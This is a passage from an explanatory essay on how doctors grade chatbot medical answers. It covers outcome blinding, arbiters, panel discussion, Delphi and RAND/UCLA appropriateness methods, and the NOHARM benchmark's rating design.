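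That check could use the same design as Reis, Reis and Kunde. Someone rewrites 100 of chatbot A's answers in chatbot B's style without changing the medical advice, and a second doctor confirms the advice is the same. Half the graders see each original and the other half see the rewrite. If they mark 12% of the originals and 7% of the rewrites as dangerous, the wording may be affecting how many errors they notice, though a gap of that size in 100 answers could be chance. Mixing in answers by other chatbots and doctors would also make it harder for graders to assume that every answer came from the product under test.

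### Hiding what happened to the patient

Knowing that a patient came to harm changes how doctors judge the care given. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of 21 cases in which something had gone wrong. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they did the reverse.

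Hiding the outcome from reviewers matters most when a developer investigates a complaint or a lawsuit, because reviewers normally hear about the harm first. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a sore calf after a long flight, and it suggests rest and tells them to see a doctor if the leg swells. A reviewer who knows that the person died of a blood clot will probably judge that answer more harshly than one who knows only what the person typed. The developer would get a fairer verdict by mixing the answer with similar ones that led to no known harm and withholding all the outcomes.

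Hiding the outcome would be a mistake when doctors are judging what was wrong with the patient, because the later diagnosis is the best evidence available. A developer may need both this label and a blinded one for the same conversation. For example, one doctor who knows the outcome might record that the patient had a clot, while others who don't know it decide whether the chatbot should have mentioned one.

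Other information about the patient can have a similar effect. In trials for ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, hospital doctors and central readers judge the same bowel video and disagree in up to 30% of cases. Kahan and colleagues report that the hospital doctors usually rate the disease as more severe, perhaps because they know how ill the patient feels. Central readers in cancer trials often don't know the patient's symptoms, and Beaumont, Iannessi and colleagues warn in *Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR) in New Therapeutic Lung Cancer Trials* (2021) that this can make some scans harder to interpret. The natural rule for chatbot answers is to show graders exactly what the chatbot could see when it replied.

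### Arbiters who know too much or too little

An arbiter who has seen the earlier verdicts may add very little. *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* (Onur, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with three anaesthetists at judging from ultrasound images whether a local anaesthetic had spread properly in the chest wall of heart surgery patients. A fourth, more senior anaesthetist set the final label after seeing the images and the three colleagues' verdicts.

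The final label matched the majority in all 115 treated patients, including 45 in whom the three doctors had split two to one, so a simple majority vote would have produced the same labels without a fourth doctor. The senior expert may have judged every case afresh and agreed each time, though even an expert who independently sided with the majority nine times out of ten would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so in all 45 split cases.

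Scoring the anaesthetists against a final label that their own votes had helped to set may also have made them look better than they were. Against that label, they achieved a balanced accuracy of 76.9% to 91.9%, and the chatbots achieved 44.6% to 66.9%. (Balanced accuracy averages the scores on successful and unsuccessful injections, so guessing gets about 50%.) Scored against each other, the anaesthetists reached only 57.7% to 72.4%. Against the individual anaesthetists, Kimi K2.6 scored 55.4% to 64.9%, and the other four chatbots stayed near 50%. Most of the gap between Kimi and the doctors therefore seems to come from the doctors' role in setting the label. Onur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show from this design that the experts were more accurate than the AI.

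In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* (Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu, 2026), two gum specialists classified 105 patients from full dental charts and X-rays. They disagreed on 12, settled five by discussion and sent the other seven to a third specialist. Data-protection rules kept this arbiter from seeing the patients' records, so the arbiter had only the short written summaries that the researchers had prepared for three chatbots.

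The cases that two specialists with full records couldn't settle therefore went to an arbiter with less information. The arbiter also had the same information as the chatbots, so an error in a summary could have misled all of them in the same way. All three chatbots matched the arbiter on all seven cases, though this may be because the cases looked clear once summarised. Leaving these cases out didn't change the study's conclusions, but in a project where readers split as often as they did in HealthBench, an arbiter with too little information would set more than a fifth of the labels.

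The rules can also limit which verdicts an arbiter can give. In the lung cancer trials that Beaumont and colleagues studied, the arbiter saw both readings and had to endorse one, even if neither seemed right. This rule makes no difference when the only options are "met" and "not met". But on a four-step scale of harm, an arbiter who has to choose between one reader's "none" and the other's "severe" can't record moderate harm.

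A chatbot developer can avoid most of these problems by giving the third doctor the same conversation, answer and instructions as the first two, but not their labels. The third doctor also shouldn't know that the answer is disputed, since that suggests it is a borderline case. Mixing the disputed answers with a random selection of agreed ones would hide this, and the third doctor's verdicts on the agreed answers would reveal some of the errors that the first two both missed.

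## Does discussion make experts more accurate or only more alike?

When two doctors disagree about an answer, a developer can ask them to discuss it instead of sending it to a third. Hospitals often do this when they review the care of patients who came to harm, hoping each reviewer will notice what the other overlooked. Researchers tested the idea with 13 physicians, who made 741 reviews of 95 patients' records. Laboratory tests had shown a serious problem in each patient, such as kidney failure or dangerously low potassium. The physicians first judged alone how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been. They then discussed the record in pairs, corrected factual mistakes and rated it again.

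| Reliability of the ratings | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Care caused the problem: same pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Care caused the problem: different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care: same pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care: different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Agreement between different pairs is what matters for a label, because a label should describe the case and so come out much the same whichever competent doctors grade it. Agreement within a pair can't show this, since two people who have just settled on a verdict will agree. Discussion barely brought the pairs closer to one another, as it would have done if it had brought each pair closer to the truth.

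If we treat the figures as intraclass correlations, we can split the variation in the ratings of cause into three parts. Before discussion, real differences between cases made up 36% of the variation, opinions shared only within a pair made up 10%, and individual differences made up 54%. Afterwards the shares were 40%, 31% and 29%. Discussion reduced the share from individual differences by 25 percentage points, but 21 of those points went to differences between pairs and only 4 to real differences between cases.

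A developer would probably average the two doctors' ratings. By the same arithmetic, the reliability of a pair's average was 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.10 + 0.54/2), or 0.49, before discussion and 0.47 afterwards. The average of two doctors from different pairs who never spoke to each other would have had a reliability of 0.53. These differences are too small to prove that discussion did harm, but it took the doctors' time without improving the combined rating.

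Even before they discussed a record, doctors in the same pair agreed more often than doctors in different pairs, probably because they had learned each other's standards on earlier cases. This could happen in any team that grades together for months. *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, for example, reports a kappa of 0.91 between two eye doctors after eight consensus meetings. That kappa is high, but it doesn't measure how often a doctor who missed the meetings would agree with them.

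The problem is more extreme in panels that score research grant applications. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) examines how panel members influence one another's scores by talking about how to use the scale. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports the level of agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance agreement. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion and 0.67 within panels afterward, but −0.05 between panels.

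### Two panels that never met

Discussion did better in the chest X-ray study by Duggan and colleagues, at least for some findings. They divided nine radiologists into two groups, and three from each group read each X-ray. When the three disagreed, they took turns rereading the image and leaving anonymous comments on a website. After two rounds, a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. The two groups never communicated, so the researchers could compare their final labels. The table gives alpha for each method. "Any one of three" means a panel reports a finding if at least one member saw it.

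| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any one of three | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy patch) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

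Replacing a single reader with a majority vote of three improved agreement on every finding. Discussion then clearly improved agreement on fractures and oedema, barely changed it on three other findings, and slightly lowered it on nodules. Some of the improvement may have come from the radiologists looking at the image again in each round rather than from discussion. A developer could test this by asking some graders to reconsider their verdicts without seeing anyone's comments.

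The two panels settled on different standards, even though discussion within each panel seemed to work for every finding and 88% of disputes ended within two rounds. For every finding except fractures, one panel ended up reporting it in 25 to 66 more images than the other did. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, both panels discussed the same image and reached opposite conclusions.

### Missed details, thresholds and classification

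Duggan and colleagues traced the disagreements to three causes. A reader may miss a finding, such as a faint fracture. Readers may see the same finding but set different thresholds for reporting it, as with slight signs of fluid. They may also classify it differently, as when one reads a cloudy patch as infection and another as fluid.

Discussion works best on missed details because the person who noticed one can point to it and the others can check. In the panel whose discussions the researchers traced, every dispute about a fracture ended with the radiologists marking it as present. The evidence is in the image, so it can persuade a different panel too. For fractures, though, reporting one whenever at least one reader saw it produced the same agreement without discussion. This rule also produces more false alarms, as it did in the Dutch screening programme.

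A dispute about a threshold gives the panel less to check, so the result depends more on who is on the panel. Sometimes a measurement helps. In one case, most of a panel thought a heart was normal until the dissenting radiologist measured its width against the chest and convinced the others. Oedema was also mainly a threshold problem, and agreement on it improved only to 0.44. The researchers had already decided to count only moderate or severe oedema, because radiologists disagreed so often about whether mild oedema was present.

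Panels settled most of their internal disputes about classification, but discussion did not increase agreement between the two panels. Members of one panel initially disagreed about whether 51 images showed an opacity or oedema. They eventually labelled 20 as opacity, 11 as oedema, 15 as both and 5 as neither. Agreement between the two panels on opacities was 0.62 before discussion and 0.61 afterwards. Duggan and colleagues suggest that some of these cases need another kind of scan.

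Graders of chatbot answers can disagree for the same reasons. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to use for a sore knee, and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen. Two doctors pass the answer, but a third points out that the combination can cause serious bleeding. The other two can look this up and will almost certainly change their verdicts, as would doctors on any other panel.

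Suppose a parent reports that a toddler has had a fever for three days, and the chatbot advises seeing a doctor "soon". One grader accepts that, and another insists on "today". *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) shows how much such thresholds can matter. Three raters judged whether 50 AI answers handled uncertainty appropriately, and they passed 54%, 52% and 70% of them. The majority verdict passed 54%, largely because the two stricter raters usually agreed. A panel with two raters as lenient as the third would probably have passed far more. Discussion could have produced a single pass rate, but whether it was nearer 52% or 70% might have depended on who argued better. It would be more useful to write "within 24 hours" into the criterion before grading starts.

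In the third case, a man reports that his blood pressure at home averages 134/84, and the chatbot tells him it isn't high. That is high blood pressure under American guidelines, but British guidance sets the limit for home readings at 135/85. A panel in Boston and a panel in Leeds could each be unanimous and give opposite labels. The panels need to know which country the man lives in, or the developer has to decide which guideline applies.

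### What eye-disease graders learned

Google researchers ran into these problems when testing software that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,813 usable photographs separately. The specialists then discussed every disagreement, partly online and partly in person, until all three gave the same grade.

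In the final grades, 210 photographs showed moderate disease or worse. Individual specialists had caught 74% to 82% of these, and a majority vote of the three caught 88%, so discussion added the other 25. That doesn't prove all 25 were correct, because Krause and colleagues treated the agreed grade as the truth. But many of the corrections were probably sound. When the researchers compared the agreed grades with a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, 36% of the differences came from missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that a colleague can point out. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like disease.

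The specialists also found that the official definitions left some boundaries between grades unclear, and many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. When judging swelling near the centre of the retina, some had been counting fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre (a disc diameter is the width of the optic nerve head), although the limit in the protocol for these photographs was one. They regraded the affected images using the one-diameter limit, but the agreed limit for another set of images in the same project was two. The same eye could therefore have received a different label in each set, even though each set was labelled consistently.

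Krause and colleagues proposed comparing separate panels as a next step. Ali, Basham and colleagues did this in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019), in which five panels, each with three retina specialists, graded the same 499 images. One panel discussed its disagreements in person, and the other four did so remotely. The remote panels' final grades agreed closely with the in-person panel's, with a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.92 to 0.96. This is far better agreement than the radiologists or the hospital reviewers reached, although quadratic weights penalise one-step differences only lightly. Two of the remote panels also graded specific features of each image. They reached consensus in fewer rounds, but their agreement with the in-person panel was no better overall.

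However, high agreement doesn't always require discussion. In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018), experienced readers at one centre graded 129 eyes by three methods, and other readers then repeated each method. Weighted kappa was above 0.8 for single readers, for majority votes and for two readers with a senior arbiter. Majority votes had the highest kappa but left 11% of images without a grade, compared with 1.5% for the other methods. Readers who share long training and a detailed scale may have few disagreements for discussion to resolve.

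Some disagreements survive even a well-organised discussion. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied 36 experts who classify recordings of sleeping patients into sleep stages. The experts worked in panels of three, and each panel classified one patient's night in 30-second segments. Jokes and dominant personalities had distracted the experts in early trials, so the final system hid their names. For each disputed segment they reviewed, they had to cite a guideline rule to support their verdict.

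The experts disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 segments, and 37% of those disputes remained after three rounds. The best predictor of a lasting dispute was disagreement about whether the recording showed a particular feature, above all the slow brain waves of deep sleep. Readers have to decide how large the waves are and how much of the segment they fill, so this is partly a threshold problem and need not contradict the result for fractures. Differences in experience also made disputes harder to settle.

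The experts said they trusted the final classification more than their own first attempt. That isn't good evidence of accuracy, since the hospital reviewers might well have felt the same about their agreed ratings. Only one panel graded each recording, so the study can't show whether another panel would have settled the disputes the same way. Its record of which rule each expert cited is still useful, because it shows which part of a guideline needs rewriting. A chatbot developer could ask graders to name the sentence in the answer and the criterion behind each verdict.

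### Testing the labels with two panels

Before relying on discussion, a developer can give the same sample of answers to two panels that never meet and measure how often their final labels match. Most HealthBench cases had too few graders for this test. The Chinese study by Zheng and colleagues came closer to it with two groups of physicians, whose agreement varied greatly from case to case. For answers by Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreement measured by Macro-F1 was below 0.6 in about 28% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for the three chatbots with the highest agreement.

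In the South African study *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), panels of two specialists studied hospital patients' files, agreed on a diagnosis and then scored an AI model's diagnosis from 1 to 5. Another panel separately scored 30 of the AI diagnoses. The correlation between the panels' rankings was only 0.40 for diagnostic accuracy and 0.29 for patient safety. But the other panel saw only the first panel's conclusions and the AI's output, not the patients' files, so the low correlations may reflect missing information as much as different standards.

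A fair test would avoid that problem by giving both panels the same material. The developer could recruit six doctors, assign them at random to two panels of three, and have each doctor grade the same 300 answers alone. Each panel would then discuss its disagreements anonymously in writing. If pairs of doctors disagreed as often as in HealthBench, about 34% of the answers would divide a panel of three, so each panel would have roughly 100 to discuss. The sample should include extra answers that earlier graders flagged as dangerous, or there may be too few to show whether the panels agree on them.

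The results might look like this for two made-up criteria:

| Criterion | Same panel, before discussion | Same panel, after | Between panels, majority vote | Between panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of a dangerous drug interaction | 80% | 97% | 86% | 95% |
| Sends the person to a doctor soon enough | 78% | 96% | 83% | 84% |

If the developer published only the agreement within panels, discussion would seem to have helped with both criteria. The comparison between panels shows that it was worth paying for only with drug interactions. With 300 answers, the margin of error on these figures is about four percentage points, so the change from 83% to 84% could easily be chance. The developer should define "soon enough" more precisely and repeat the test on new answers, because the panels have already discussed the old ones.

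Even agreement between panels doesn't prove that a label is right. Bassett and colleagues gave their most senior specialists 20 cases in which the AI models and an expert panel disagreed most, along with both sides' diagnoses. The results favoured the AI models over the original panels. These were extreme cases, so they can't show how often the panels were wrong overall.

Measuring accuracy directly requires cases with known answers. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) found in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* that discussion can improve accuracy on such cases, in a study of online workers who classified texts. A developer could create medical cases with known answers by adding one serious mistake, such as a tenfold overdose, to each of 100 sound chatbot answers and mixing these with unaltered ones. If doctors catch 70 of the mistakes by majority vote and 85 after discussion,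 without rejecting more of the sound answers, discussion has made them more accurate at finding that kind of mistake. The test wouldn't show whether they are right about other judgments, such as how soon a feverish toddler needs to see a doctor.

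## What can Delphi and appropriateness panels settle?

The radiologists who discussed X-rays mostly ended up agreeing with their own panel, but a second panel often set a different standard. Two methods developed at RAND, an American research institute, let experts learn from one another while limiting the pressure to conform. The first, Delphi, is widely used to write medical recommendations. The second, the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, is the basis of NOHARM, a benchmark that scores AI systems by how much harm their medical advice could do.

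### Delphi

RAND dates Delphi to the late 1940s and early 1950s. Its early uses were military, technological and economic forecasts. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe its aim as getting the most reliable consensus a group of experts can give.

In the classic version of Delphi, the experts never meet. Each answers a questionnaire alone, and the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers. The experts then answer again, and the rounds continue until the panel meets a stopping rule, which the organisers should set in advance. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose estimate falls outside the middle half of the answers may defend or reconsider it. The group's verdict is a statistic, such as the median of the last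 round, so the experts don't have to agree.

Suppose twelve doctors each estimate how many hours a toddler with a three-day fever can safely wait to see a doctor. The median is 24 hours, and the middle half of the answers runs from 12 to 36. One doctor answers 2 hours and explains that the parent's message doesn't rule out a stiff neck. In the next round, the others see that reason but not who gave it or how senior that doctor is.

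In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested the procedure on university students who estimated facts of the kind found in an almanac. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimates more accurate and face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. Dalkey blames dominant talkers, irrelevant conversation and pressure to conform. He also found that the average error grew with the spread of the first answers, so a wide spread suggests a larger error. But doctors who decide how long a feverish toddler can wait are in a different position, because the students' questions had known answers and the students had no professional reputation to defend.

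Researchers also differ widely on when a panel has reached consensus. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies. Most defined consensus as a percentage of panellists who agree, but the required percentage ranged from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%. Some studies counted a single point on the rating scale, and others combined neighbouring points. If 11 of 20 panellists strongly agree with a statement, 5 agree and 4 do neither, agreement is 55% when only "strongly agree" counts and 80% when both do. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which summarises earlier reviews, reports cut-offs as low as 20%. In three of those reviews, fewer than half of the studies had defined consensus in advance, and a team that sets its threshold after seeing the ratings can nearly always choose one that they meet.

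Telling panellists how close they are to consensus may change their answers. Schifano and Niederberger cite a study in which panellists moved towards the group more readily once its agreement exceeded 75%. They also warn that some experts may side with the majority just to end the survey.

Two reporting guidelines from 2024 should make these choices easier to see. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 items that a paper on any consensus method should report. DELPHISTAR is a similar guideline for Delphi studies in the health and social sciences. The ACCORD team used a Delphi panel to write its list, with an 80% threshold set beforehand and at least two rounds of voting on each item. Of the 72 people who joined the panel, 51 completed the third round. Such losses are worth reporting, since agreement can rise simply because dissenters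 leave. ACCORD doesn't tell researchers how to run a panel, though, and a fully reported consensus can still be wrong.

### The RAND/UCLA method, step by step

Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the Appropriateness Method in the 1980s. They wanted to know how often patients had procedures they didn't need, or missed ones they did. Clinical trials covered too few kinds of patient to answer this, so the researchers used expert judgement to fill the gaps. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) sets out the steps.

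The organisers first review the research on a procedure, which takes at least six months of work if no earlier review exists. Every panellist receives the review, so they all start from the same evidence.

Clinicians and researchers then sort the possible patients into scenarios by symptoms, history and test results. Each scenario must be specific enough for one verdict to apply to every patient in it, and no patient should fit more than one. One scenario for heart procedures describes a person with two diseased arteries, a weakened heart, a very positive stress test, a low to moderate surgical risk, and severe angina despite the best drug treatment. Lists have ranged from about 200 to more than 3,000 scenarios.

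A panel has 7 to 15 members, traditionally nine, and usually mixes specialties. Each member, working alone, rates the procedure in every scenario from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). Members assume an average patient, doctor and hospital, and ignore cost. A 5 can mean either that benefit and harm are about equal or that the rater can't tell.

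The members then meet for a day or two, which members of a classic Delphi panel don't do. Each receives a sheet showing their own ratings and the spread of the whole panel's ratings. A moderator leads them in discussing the scenarios they rated differently, and they can rewrite a scenario if they find they had different patients in mind. Afterwards each member rates every scenario again, alone. The moderator doesn't push for consensus, because the purpose is to separate real disagreement from fatigue and misunderstanding.

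The meeting seems to remove some mistakes. *The consistency of panelists' appropriateness ratings* looked for clinically contradictory ratings in a panel on rectal cancer. In scenarios before surgery, the rate of contradictions fell from 5.62% to 2.25% after the meeting, though part of the fall may come from rating everything a second time.

The verdict is "inappropriate" if the median of the final ratings is 1 to 3, "uncertain" if it is 4 to 6, and "appropriate" if it is 7 to 9. If the panel disagrees, the verdict is "uncertain" whatever the median. On a nine-member panel, disagreement usually means that at least three members rate the procedure from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9.

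Nine doctors could use the same method to write a rule for a chatbot. Suppose the scenario is a 60-year-old who has recently felt tightness in the chest when climbing stairs. It goes away with rest, and the person feels well now. The panel rates the advice to go to an emergency department the same day, with these made-up results:

| Round | Ratings, lowest to highest | Median | Ratings of 1 to 3 | Ratings of 7 to 9 | Verdict |
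|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Uncertain, because of disagreement |
| Second | 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 1 | 7 | Appropriate |

At the meeting, the panel learns that the three low raters took "recently" to mean several months without change, while most of the others pictured tightness that began this week and was getting worse. The panel rewrites the scenario to describe the patient who is getting worse, and two of the low raters change their minds. The patient with stable symptoms gets a separate scenario.

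Under the rule for disagreement, a one-point change in a single rating can change the verdict. If one of the 3s in the first round had been a 4, only two ratings would have been low, and the verdict would have been "appropriate" before anyone noticed the misunderstanding.

In a third round, panellists may rate whether an appropriate procedure is also necessary, meaning that failing to offer it would be improper care, that it has a reasonable chance of helping, and that the benefit is not small. For a chatbot, this separates advice that an answer may contain from advice that it must contain. A panellist who rates a same-day emergency visit as appropriate might also accept an urgent appointment the next morning. If most of the panel would accept the appointment, graders shouldn't fail an answer for recommending it.

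### Would another panel reach the same verdict?

In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) compared separate expert panels given the same scenarios, which most studies of discussion do not do. They studied two procedures, hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. For each procedure, they drew three nine-member panels at random from lists of nominated experts.

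| What the panels decided | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa across all three |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary procedure inappropriate or not | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate or not | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |
| Coronary procedure necessary or not | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |

The panels were most consistent about what doctors must do. Raw agreement was about as high on which coronary procedures were inappropriate, but kappa was much lower, probably because the panels rated only about one scenario in twenty as inappropriate.

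These differences had large effects when the researchers applied the criteria to real patients. The share of procedures classed as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, which presumably means it was twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. The share classed as necessary varied by only 20%. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the criteria may help to compare groups of patients but shouldn't by themselves direct an individual's care. *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), a later review that Shekelle co-wrote, is more favourable.

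Fitch and colleagues suspect that the method is most reliable where the research is strongest, as it was for the coronary procedures. The raw agreement fits that idea, but the kappas for inappropriate use are almost identical.

Who sits on the panel also affects the verdicts. In studies that Fitch and colleagues cite, doctors who perform a procedure rated it highest, those in related specialties came next, and primary care doctors rated it lowest. A panel drawn from one specialty therefore tends to find more scenarios appropriate than a mixed one. A panel writing rules for a chatbot could have a similar problem. Emergency doctors see many of the people who waited and got worse, while GPs see many more who recovered without treatment. A developer might get stricter rules on chest pain just by inviting more emergency doctors, so the published rules should state who was on the panel and how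 the developer chose them.

### How NOHARM built its standard

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) adapted the RAND/UCLA method to test AI. Its cases came from 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the chart. Of these, 4,356 were recent and had a reply. Three physicians picked 149 with enough detail and clinical importance. Specialists then reviewed those, and an objection from any one specialist excluded a case. The final benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

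The cases keep much of the uncertainty in the original questions, although the team altered details to protect patients and made small changes or additions to 61% of cases. In one, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5's answer was to hold the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist. Wu and colleagues present Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer, to go ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs, as the weaker one.

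Eight language models then proposed 17,278 actions a doctor might take in the cases, both good and bad, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting an antibiotic. A physician merged the duplicates with help from two language models, which left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Physicians checked whether each one was plausible.

Three doctors rated each action without seeing one another's ratings. In at least some specialties, and perhaps most, two were specialists and one was a general internist. In the rest, all three were specialists. In total, 29 physicians gave 12,747 ratings. They used the 1-to-9 scale, combined with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. The low end is for actions that would harm the patient and the high end is for actions whose absence would, so the scale covers errors of both commission and omission.

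The three ratings fell within three adjacent points, such as 7, 8 and 9, for 95.5% of the actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate. That figure excludes the uncertain actions, where doctors would probably disagree most.

In a 2026 revision of the study, AI systems gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe. Doing nothing would have had that potential in 37% of cases. The first version tested 31 models and found a range of about 9% to 22%, with 29% for a program that only offered reassurance. Since doing nothing can't have become more dangerous, changes to the cases or the scoring probably explain the rise from 29% to 37%. Comparing the two ranges is therefore a poor way to tell whether AI has become safer. Wu and colleagues caution that the rates describe a selected set of cases and don't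 show how often patients come to harm in practice.

Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. In the first version, omissions made up half of all harmful errors but 76.6% of severe ones. This is partly due to the list of actions, since a program that chose from the list at random would also have made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission. Even so, a doctor who checked these answers only for harmful advice, like the graders in the iron tablet example, would have missed most of the severe errors.

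Safety scores were highest for models that recommended a moderate share of debatable actions, and lower for cautious models that recommended very few and for models that recommended very many. GPT-5 was restrained by default, and its safety score rose when the researchers prompted it to be less restrained. The same change lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already recommending more.

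### What NOHARM changed, and at what price

| | RAND/UCLA method | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|
| What doctors rate | A procedure for a type of patient | An action for one patient |
| Who drafts the list | Clinicians and researchers | Eight language models, with physicians checking |
| Raters for each item | 7 to 15 | 3 |
| Rounds | Two, with a meeting | One |
| Test of agreement | Ratings at both ends of the scale count as disagreement | All three ratings within three adjacent points |

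Using three raters saved a lot of work. A nine-member panel for each specialty would have required 90 doctors instead of 29. Two rounds of rating by those panels would have required 76,482 ratings, six times as many, in addition to the meetings.

But a small group makes concordance easier to reach. If every rater had the same independent chance of landing within the three-point range, a concordance rate of 95.5% for three raters would correspond to about 87% for nine. In a group of three, one doctor with unusual views also has a third of the votes.

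Three raters can still detect a badly divided question. If we drew three doctors at random from the nine in the first round of the chest pain example, their ratings would fall within three adjacent points only about 15% of the time. But three raters can't show whether a lone dissenter represents a third of the profession or almost none of it.

Without a meeting, the ratings stay independent, but misreadings go uncorrected. This probably matters less in NOHARM than in the chest pain example, because raters see a description of a specific patient. A compromise that would take little work is to ask the three doctors to reconsider only the actions with discordant ratings. Fewer than 200 of the actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate would need this, though the uncertain ones could add many more.

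Using language models to draft the list is harder to judge. They produced far more suggestions than a few doctors would have written, including the kind of plausible bad advice that AI systems give. But the list limits which omissions the benchmark can count. If none of the eight models suggested the test for a rare diagnosis and no physician added it, a system that misses the diagnosis loses no points. Some of the models that helped to write the list, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, were also tested. Their good suggestions were likely to be on the list, whereas another system's might not be. The team could measure the problem by asking specialists to write their own lists for ten cases, without seeing the models' suggestions, and counting what the models missed.

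The mix of raters could also affect the results. Most were specialists. If specialists are quicker than GPs to call tests in their own field essential, a system that leaves out such a test will look more dangerous. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflect practice at academic medical centres.

### Panels for rules, graders for answers

A full panel is too slow to grade chatbot answers one at a time. If reading and rating an answer takes three minutes, nine doctors who each rate 5,000 answers twice will spend a combined 4,500 hours, not counting the meeting. The developer will have to start again when a new model produces different answers.

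Panels are better suited to setting standing rules, such as what an answer about chest pain must contain. If a panel divided chest pain into 40 scenarios and rated ten pieces of advice for each, each doctor would make 400 ratings per round. Fitch and colleagues estimate that a practised panellist can make 150 to 200 ratings an hour, so each round would take two or three hours, plus a day or so for the meeting. Graders could then apply the rules to every answer about chest pain, whichever model wrote it.

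NOHARM has part of this advantage. Its doctors rated actions rather than answers, so the team can test a new model without asking the doctors for new ratings. But each rating applies only to one patient's case, so the ratings aren't rules for other patients.

Doctors' disagreements over HealthBench's consensus criteria suggest that general rules can be hard to apply. A criterion such as "recommends emergency care when appropriate" leaves each grader to decide what is appropriate. An appropriateness panel would have to specify the symptoms, their duration and how soon the person should be seen.

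Someone still has to decide whether a given answer satisfies the rule. For example, a chatbot might tell the person with chest tightness that "it would be wise to get this looked at soon", and someone must judge whether that counts as sending them to hospital today. Two independent graders and an arbiter can make these judgments much more cheaply than a panel. Graders will also find conversations that fit none of the scenarios. It would be better to save these for the panel's next meeting than to let each grader invent a rule.

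An "uncertain" verdict is useful to graders too, because they then know not to reward or penalise the advice. *Appropriateness rating*, a guide to criteria for medical imaging, makes such verdicts public. When most committee members' ratings differ from the median, the published verdict is "may be appropriate", with a score of 5 and a note that the committee disagreed.

Some disagreements will persist because panellists accept different amounts of risk. Patients bear the risk, so they have a strong claim to help set the limit that graders will apply. About a quarter of the Delphi studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed included patients or other affected people.

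### When the consensus is out of date

A panel records what most experts believe at the time, which can be wrong. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of high-risk babies to withhold peanuts until the age of three. It withdrew the advice in 2008, and in a 2015 trial, feeding peanuts to such babies early prevented most peanut allergies. A panel in 2005 might well have agreed that parents should withhold peanuts, and graders applying that rule would have failed a chatbot that recommended early feeding.

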